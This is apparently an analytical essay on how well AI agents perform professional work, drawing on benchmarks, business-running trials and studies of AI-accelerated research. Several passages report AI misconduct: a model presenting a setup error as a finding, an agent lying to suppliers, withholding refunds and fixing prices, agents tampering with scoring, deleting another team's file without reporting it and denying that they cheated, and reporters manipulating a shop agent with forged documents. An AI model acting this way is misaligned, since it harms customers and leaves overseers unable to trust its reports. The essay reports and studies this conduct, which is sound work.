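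The loop itself may have contributed. The newer models had revised their work until an AI critic found no more faults, and the earlier ones apparently had not. Any remaining faults would then tend to be ones an AI judge also misses. Work that looks better may also be harder to judge. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but not for estimating how much paid work they can do.

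### Projects that take people longer are not harder for agents

METR's time horizon depends on models succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety tested this on freelance work and found that agents did as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. The slope $\beta$ in METR's formula would therefore be close to zero, and the success rate would not cross 50% at any project length.

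The agents could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or testing a game by playing it in real time. Yet in minutes they could produce digital art or code that would take a person hours. They succeeded on so few jobs that a weak relationship between job length and success would be hard to detect, but a strong one like that on METR's software tasks should have shown up.

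This also counts against the idea that accumulated errors explain most failures on these projects, since longer projects should then fail more often. It doesn't rule the idea out, because human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent has to get right. An illustrator may spend 30 hours on a drawing that an image generator produces in one step, while a short transcription requires a correct decision about every note.

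### Why GDPval looks so different

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, from autumn 2025, seems to measure much the same thing, but its results are far more favourable to models. *DAYJOB* describes it as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. According to *ShellBench* (2026), experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model completed at most 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI may have let the model reason for longer, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

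Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes the disagreement to the content and context of the tasks. A GDPval task usually asks for a single deliverable, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and supplies the material. Expert graders rated 89% of the 220 tasks in GDPval's public subset as well specified. Clear instructions must help, but the kind of product probably explains more of the gap, because Mazeika and colleagues also made sure their briefs and files contained everything the job needed. A model can check a memo by rereading the text, but to check an animation it has to watch the whole thing and notice when the picture falls behind the voice.

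That skill has probably improved since July. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes the model as the best in the world at operating a computer. If that is true, Astra should do considerably better than GPT-5.5 on the freelance projects, and a new round of the index would test that.

GDPval is the closer match for the consulting firm because its analysts write documents. But a GDPval task starts after someone has decided which document the client needs, collected the relevant files and explained what a good one contains. In many jobs, those steps take up a good part of the week.

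### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers professional computer work more evenly and keeps the scoring automatic. The researchers started with the US government's list of occupations, dropped those whose main work isn't digital and grouped the rest into 55 fields. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The researchers have collected 1,490 tasks but published only about a tenth, so that developers can't train on the rest.

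A task qualifies only if its result can be checked without relying on anyone's taste. Rebuilding a particular existing game qualifies because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original, but "Design a role-playing game with monsters" doesn't. The agent works on a remote computer with the software an expert would use and saves its files in an output folder. A scoring program then compares the files with a reference solution that the agent can't see. The agent passes a task only if it completes all of it, though a separate score gives partial credit.

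The strongest agent in the June paper was GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It completed 82% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, but passed less than half of the tasks in the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and under 10% of those in the hardest. Most other agents scored close to zero on the hardest tier.

Scores rose over the following months. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers the benchmark's first public version, lists GPT-5.5 at 26.6% overall and Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2%. On what appears to be the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 scored 2.6% and Opus 5.5 15.8%. The percentages fit a tier of 38 tasks, in which case Opus 5.5 passed six and GPT-5.5 passed one.

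Prices fell faster. GPT-5.5 cost about $600 for the whole run, while GPT-6 Luna, a small model OpenAI released later in the year, passed almost as many tasks (25%) for $21, or about 14 cents a task. At that price, a client could afford many failed attempts if checking them were also cheap.

A revised version has 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard with 45.9%, but by late November GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 47.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the same models scored higher on the revised version than on the original, Opus 5.5 by five points and GPT-6 Astra by eight. Still, the best agents now complete nearly half of the revised tasks, while the June leader would probably have completed little more than a quarter of them.

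The two benchmarks rank models differently on professional work. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, but scored slightly lower on Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during its tests, which would explain some of the difference. Human judges also reward a professional finish, which an automated check misses unless it was written to test for it.

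Results on narrower tests of office work vary widely. In January 2026, the best score on *APEX-Agents* (2026) was 24%. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks and estimated that each would take one or two hours. By November, the best agents passed 46% of the tasks on a legal benchmark from Snorkel, but only 16% on MBABench 2.0, which involves building financial models in spreadsheets. The consulting firm would need both kinds of work, and could learn little about either from an average of the two scores.

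### Epoch's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It scored the results on the criteria its staff would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

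This doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. The researchers say they would have rejected or sent back every deliverable if a colleague had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

A model can score high on individual criteria and still complete very few tasks, for the same reason that small errors add up over many steps. If a task has ten independent criteria, a model that meets each one 65% of the time meets all ten about 1% of the time. A model that meets each one 95% of the time meets all ten about 60% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, so pass rates can be higher than this calculation suggests. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 had a partial-credit score of 63% and passed 38%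 of the tasks outright. But the example shows why a firm might see little benefit for years while models steadily improve, and then a large benefit within a short time.

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment testing other models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model being tested had given any answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

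An experienced researcher might make the first mistake, since it is easy to set a limit too low. But if a block of runs produced no answers, she would normally suspect the setup, and reading a few of the outputs would show whether she was right. The second mistake is also worse for an employer, because a false finding is harder to notice than a crashed program and can end up in a published report unless a colleague checks it.

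Fable 5.1's trouble with a graphic was easier to spot. The researchers gave it many examples of Epoch's style, but it produced a chart crowded with too much information to take in, while the staff designer had made a simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. METR had a similar experience when it had models design evaluations. This weakness would also affect an analyst's job, since she learns a firm's style largely by looking at past work.

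Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing it lowers the average, so the 65% describes the tasks that remain difficult rather than everything the staff do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models do well, the score could stay the same for years while Epoch's staff do less and less of the work themselves.

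### Running a shop

All these tests end when the agent hands in its work, whereas in a job, one week's decisions affect the next week's work. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous agents, have tried to reproduce this by having models run small businesses.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a trial that spring in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and dealt with customers on Slack, the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. It kept notes because the full record of its work was too long for its context window.

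The shop lost money, and its value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but offered them again within days. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a day or so around 1 April, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but thought that better instructions and tools could fix most of the problems.

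Andon Labs had already built a simulated version that anyone could repeat. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The model had to find products, order them by email, set prices and restock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But in its worst run, the model ended with less than the initial $500.

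The bad runs usually started with a small misunderstanding. In one, the model assumed that an order had arrived before it had, failed to restock, and decided that the business had closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Models rarely recovered from such episodes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, which suggests that forgetting was not the main cause. The pattern looks more like self-conditioning, in which each strange message makes another more likely.

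Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, runs for a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at release, ended the year with about $5,500 on average. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended it with about $8,000. Both models kept a business going for a year without the breakdowns seen in the first version of the benchmark, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. Much stronger models have come out since February, so agents can probably earn much more now.

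Owners also care about how a business makes its profit. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds it didn't pay, lied to suppliers about its dealings with their competitors, and, in a version of the test with several agents, agreed on prices with its rivals. Its instructions had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. A person running a real shop would normally understand that such an instruction doesn't permit cheating customers.

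The real shop improved too. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, had nearly eliminated its loss-making weeks, and that Anthropic had opened more shops in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined, helped much less. It ran on the same kind of model and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

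Customers could still manipulate the agent. When *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of it run a vending machine in its newsroom that month, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. After Andon Labs added the chief executive agent, the reporters forged board documents suspending its authority, and prices went back to zero. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Reporters trying to break a system are a harsher test than most customers, and the shops at Anthropic mostly made money over the same period. But a shop open to the public would get some customers like that, and the agent would have to refuse them without a supervisor.

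## Whether missing cognition explains what remains out of reach

Reporters could empty the newsroom's vending machine because the agent running it didn't need anyone's approval to give a discount. A manager whose only duty was to approve discounts would have prevented most of the loss, even though the agent would have been just as easy to fool. A job can still get done when an agent lacks something the job requires, if somebody else supplies it.

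That suggests a way to test whether lacking a capacity puts the work out of a model's reach. Someone can supply what is missing from outside, as full context, notes, a critic or a person who sets the goals, and see whether the failure disappears. If it does, the lack probably caused the failure, but the work is within reach of anyone who can supply what is missing with less effort than the work itself would take. If the failure remains, the agent lacks something else as well.

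Some experiments described earlier amount to this test. Agents stopped breaking a company's rules after compaction once the scaffold copied those rules back into the context. GPT-6 Astra got nearly the top score on unfamiliar games once it could keep its earlier reasoning. In both cases the agent was missing information, and ordinary software supplied it. Longer reasoning helped much less with questions about pictures, so too little reasoning was probably not the main problem there.

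The result has to account for human time, because a manager who explains every step to an agent has done most of the job herself. Supplying what an agent lacks may also help for an unexpected reason, as with the memory agent that was about as useful without its memory.

### Work that agents still fail at

The table lists the main kinds of work still out of reach, grouped by what agents seem to lack, with the best-supported explanation at the top.

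| Apparent lack | Example | What somebody could supply | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual and specialist-software skill | Making a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom | A critic who can see the faults | Strong |
| Reliability without review | Paying a firm's invoices with nobody checking | Automatic checks and spending limits | Strong for the errors, mixed for the cause |
| Knowledge gained only on the job | Predicting which proposals a partner will want | Her past decisions and reasons | Good for facts, weak for taste |
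| Judgement without quick feedback | Designing an AI evaluation that METR would use | A goal and the reasons for past rejections | Weak |
| Dealing with people over months | Keeping a client through a year-long project | A full record, and a person for difficult decisions | Very weak |

Missing context can't easily explain the bathroom case, because the freelance briefs and files contained what a professional needed. An AI critic doesn't supply what is missing either, since it has the same trouble with 3D software as the agent it criticises. A human critic might, but nobody seems to have measured how many rounds of comments the agent would need before a client accepted its work. The Center for AI Safety found that newer AI models produced visibly more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models. The agents do seem to lack an ability here, but developers are improving it without continual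 learning.

An agent that handles 99.5% of invoices correctly still pays five in every thousand wrongly. A reviewer would catch many of those errors, but the agent would then no longer be working without review. Many firms don't let an employee make large payments alone either. Software can do part of the reviewer's job by comparing each invoice with the purchase order and holding back any that don't match. The errors have no single cause, since a misread digit, a misunderstood request or a forged invoice can each lead to a wrong payment.

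Knowledge of a particular workplace passes the test when it consists of facts, as the copied rule showed. Taste is harder to supply, since Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and still got a crowded chart. But models may have improved at picking clips for Patel, where he rated them five out of ten in 2025, with nothing more than notes. A sponsor's message published with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an agent that reads the transcript of each rough cut, uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits and sends him its best clip candidates. The message is an advertisement, and Patel still reviews the candidates. A better test would be to give an agent six months of a human editor's drafts, comments and audience figures, and compare its next videos with the editor's.

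The usual way to supply the judgement a model lacks is to have a person choose the goal, as OpenAI does with its automated research intern. But choosing the goal may take most of the judgement, in which case the person is still doing the difficult part. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that we lack good ways to measure models on such work partly because we struggle to judge people doing it. It's therefore hard to say how far behind people the models are.

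There is least evidence about long relationships because most benchmarks leave clients out. No public test appears to have followed an agent and an ordinary client through a year of work. A record of every conversation would help an agent keep track of promises, but it wouldn't have protected the newsroom's shop, because the agent there had the forged board documents in front of it and treated them as genuine.

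### The last fifth of a job

Even a small remainder that only a person can do limits what agents contribute. Suppose agents do a share $a$ of a job instantly, and checking their work takes a fraction $c$ of the time a person would have needed to do it. Output per person then rises by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + ac}$$

If agents do 80% of the job and nobody checks their work, the person spends a fifth of the old time on each job and can do five times as many. If checking takes a tenth of the time that the delegated work used to take, the person can do 3.6 times as many. If it takes a quarter, the person can do 2.5 times as many. If checking takes a tenth and the person also has to redo a tenth of the delegated work, the increase is 2.8 times instead of 3.6.

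Making the agents faster doesn't raise the ceiling on the speedup, since the formula already treats them as instant. Giving them more of the job does raise it. Without checking, going from 90% of the job to 95% halves the remaining work and raises the ceiling from tenfold to twentyfold.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made a similar argument to Patel in September 2026. He said that research and engineering still get held up wherever a model is weaker, has worse judgement or can't check itself well enough. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times more productive.

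The arithmetic is right, but it applies to any step that needs a person, whatever the reason. If a partner at the consulting firm has to sign every assessment and wants an hour to read it first, the ceiling is the same even if the model could judge the proposal as well as she can.

### Reorganising the work

The ceiling also depends on everyone continuing to do the same mix of work. If assessments become almost free, the consulting firm might assess hundreds of small projects that were never worth an analyst's time, or prepare three versions of a bid for the partner to choose from.

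In a July note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard formula from economics that allows for this. Let $\beta$ be the share of time people spent on the automatable work before AI, and $g$ the speed-up that AI brings to it. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If people divide their time sensibly, total output rises by

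$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

At $\sigma = 0$, the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and extra assessments are worthless without extra partner time. The formula then becomes

$$U = \frac{1}{\beta/g + (1-\beta)}$$

With $\beta$ at 80% and an enormous speed-up, this gives the fivefold ceiling again. The ceiling rises to 25-fold at $\sigma = 0.5$, and there is no ceiling once $\sigma$ reaches 1. So the bottleneck argument is strongest when nobody can find a good use for more of what agents produce.

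Kwa applied the formula to Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed they used to spend half their time coding. If code were useful only in a fixed ratio to the rest of their work, they could have at most doubled their code, even with instant coding. So an eightfold rise seems to rule out a strict bottleneck. When $\sigma$ is 1, research output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, and Kwa found the gain changes little for other plausible values of $\sigma$. Because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, he settled on a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

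That depends on the extra code being worth writing. Kwa says people at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as an interactive map of how a project's tasks depend on one another. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Correcting for that would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter under his note described a less encouraging reorganisation, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

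People's own reports can't establish how much they gain from AI. METR (2026) published a survey in May in which technical workers estimated that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, because people use AI for jobs that would have taken a long time but don't matter much. Workers may not know whether they are faster, either. Kwa recalls that the developers in the early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about as much.

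### How fast Anthropic improves its models

AI companies have the strongest models, staff who know how to use them and a strong incentive to remove bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

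METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

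METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But AI couldn't yet, without people, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The agents therefore seem to have sped up a very long project while people still supplied much of the direction. This counts against the idea that frozen weights make models useless for long-horizon work, but it isn't evidence that they can do an employee's job unsupervised.

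Ajeya Cotra thinks the human speed-up must be much larger than two. In her own analysis, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall progress as the product of better algorithms and more training compute. If the compute grew no faster than before, better algorithms must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress $A$ rises only with the square root of labour $L$, so

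$$L = A^2$$

and the researchers must be working as if they were four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about twelve.

A tenfold gain would mean that people had found ways around the fivefold limit or that agents did at least nine tenths of the old work. But squaring the speed-up in algorithms also magnifies any error in it. If better algorithms arrived only 1.5 times as fast, the first step would require labour to be 2.25 times as fast, not four to nine times. A few months earlier, Kwa's estimate from code was 2.5. The two estimates cover different periods and different parts of the work, but they show how little outsiders know about the size of the effect.

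METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Outsiders therefore can't check whether people are still needed for their judgement, for access to scarce computers or for something else.

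A company may also publish less about its own speed-up than it knows. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic estimated a factor just below two and considered a higher one plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a figure in the private version.

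### A trial with two models

A controlled experiment can show more directly whether the model or the person limits the work. But in February, METR (2026) reported that its second productivity trial had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The developers who valued AI most were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understated AI's effect.

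METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gets round this by giving everyone AI. In a small pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus group after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast:

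$$\frac{8}{4.4} \approx 1.8$$

Both groups had people to set goals, notice mistakes and remember what they had tried. That didn't make up for the weaker model, so the model's own ability must have been holding the Opus group back. But the result doesn't show which ability, and neither model could learn from the task by changing its weights. The task also suited AI, because a running time gives quick and exact feedback. METR published the pilot as an unpolished note, and a single task can't establish how much faster Fable 5 would make a researcher in general.

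### When the model isn't the obstacle

An agent can have every ability a job requires and still be unable to do the job because it lacks access. The consulting firm's agent can't use a client's accounting system without a login, and a client may refuse to give one to software. If creating an account fixes the failure, the agent lacked access rather than cognition. Giving the agent context often depends on access too, since much of what an analyst knows comes from meetings the agent can't attend.

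Legal responsibility doesn't depend on ability either. Where the law requires a licensed auditor to sign a set of accounts, a better model can prepare the accounts, but the auditor must still sign them. A firm may also want a person to take responsibility for advice that could lead to a lawsuit. Price can rule out an agent too, but it is easier to change, and some agents already cost only cents per task.

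Adoption can lag behind all of these. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which found that workplace use of AI fell short of the industry's claims. In an earlier survey by economists connected with the bank, workers who used generative AI in late 2024 said it saved them about 5% of their working hours. Models have changed a great deal since then, so that figure is weak evidence of what they can do now.

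Even a current adoption figure couldn't show a cognitive limit by itself. If only one firm in ten lets an agent handle its invoices, the reason could be that agents make too many mistakes. It could equally be that the accounting software can't connect to an agent, that insurers object, or that managers haven't tried agents again since a bad experience in 2025. High adoption wouldn't rule out a cognitive limit either, because people also adopt tools that need constant supervision.

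To separate these causes, one would change the model and keep everything else the same, as METR's trial did deliberately. Karpathy's experience came close to an unplanned version of this test. The law, his job and his access to his own files presumably didn't change in late 2025, yet within weeks of new models coming out he was leaving most of his code to agents. In his case, the earlier models had been the obstacle. If a firm's use stays low through several such releases, the cause is more likely to be something in the firm.

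How long people let agents work alone also depends on more than the agents' ability. Ftrain quotes an Anthropic study in which only one in a thousand Claude Code turns (stretches of work by the agent) lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly, partly because users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions. Some of those interruptions prevent mistakes, and others are probably habit.

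### Agents that cheat

A manager has good reason to keep interrupting an agent that might cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

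*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. This wide range suggests that cheating results from how developers train their models and is not inherent to language models. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated even though it, like the other two, is not known to learn continually from its users.

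Giving models a rule from outside helps, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for instance by looking up published solutions. A prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut this to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Because the exercises involve hacking, the rates may be higher than in office work.

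A manager also can't rely on asking the agent what it did. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The manager would have to check the files or the record of the agent's actions, which takes longer than reading its summary.

Even Astra's rate is high enough to matter over many tasks. If each of 100 tasks carried an independent 0.8% risk, the chance of at least one case of cheating would be

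$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

Everyday tasks may give an agent less reason to misbehave than Gray Swan's scenarios do. But a firm that can't tell in advance which of a hundred tasks will go wrong has to check them all or accept the loss when one does. Accepting the loss is sensible when a mistake costs a few dollars, but if a mistake could delete another team's work, somebody will keep checking. The hours spent checking reduce the gain from using the agent, even if it might have done 99 of the tasks well.
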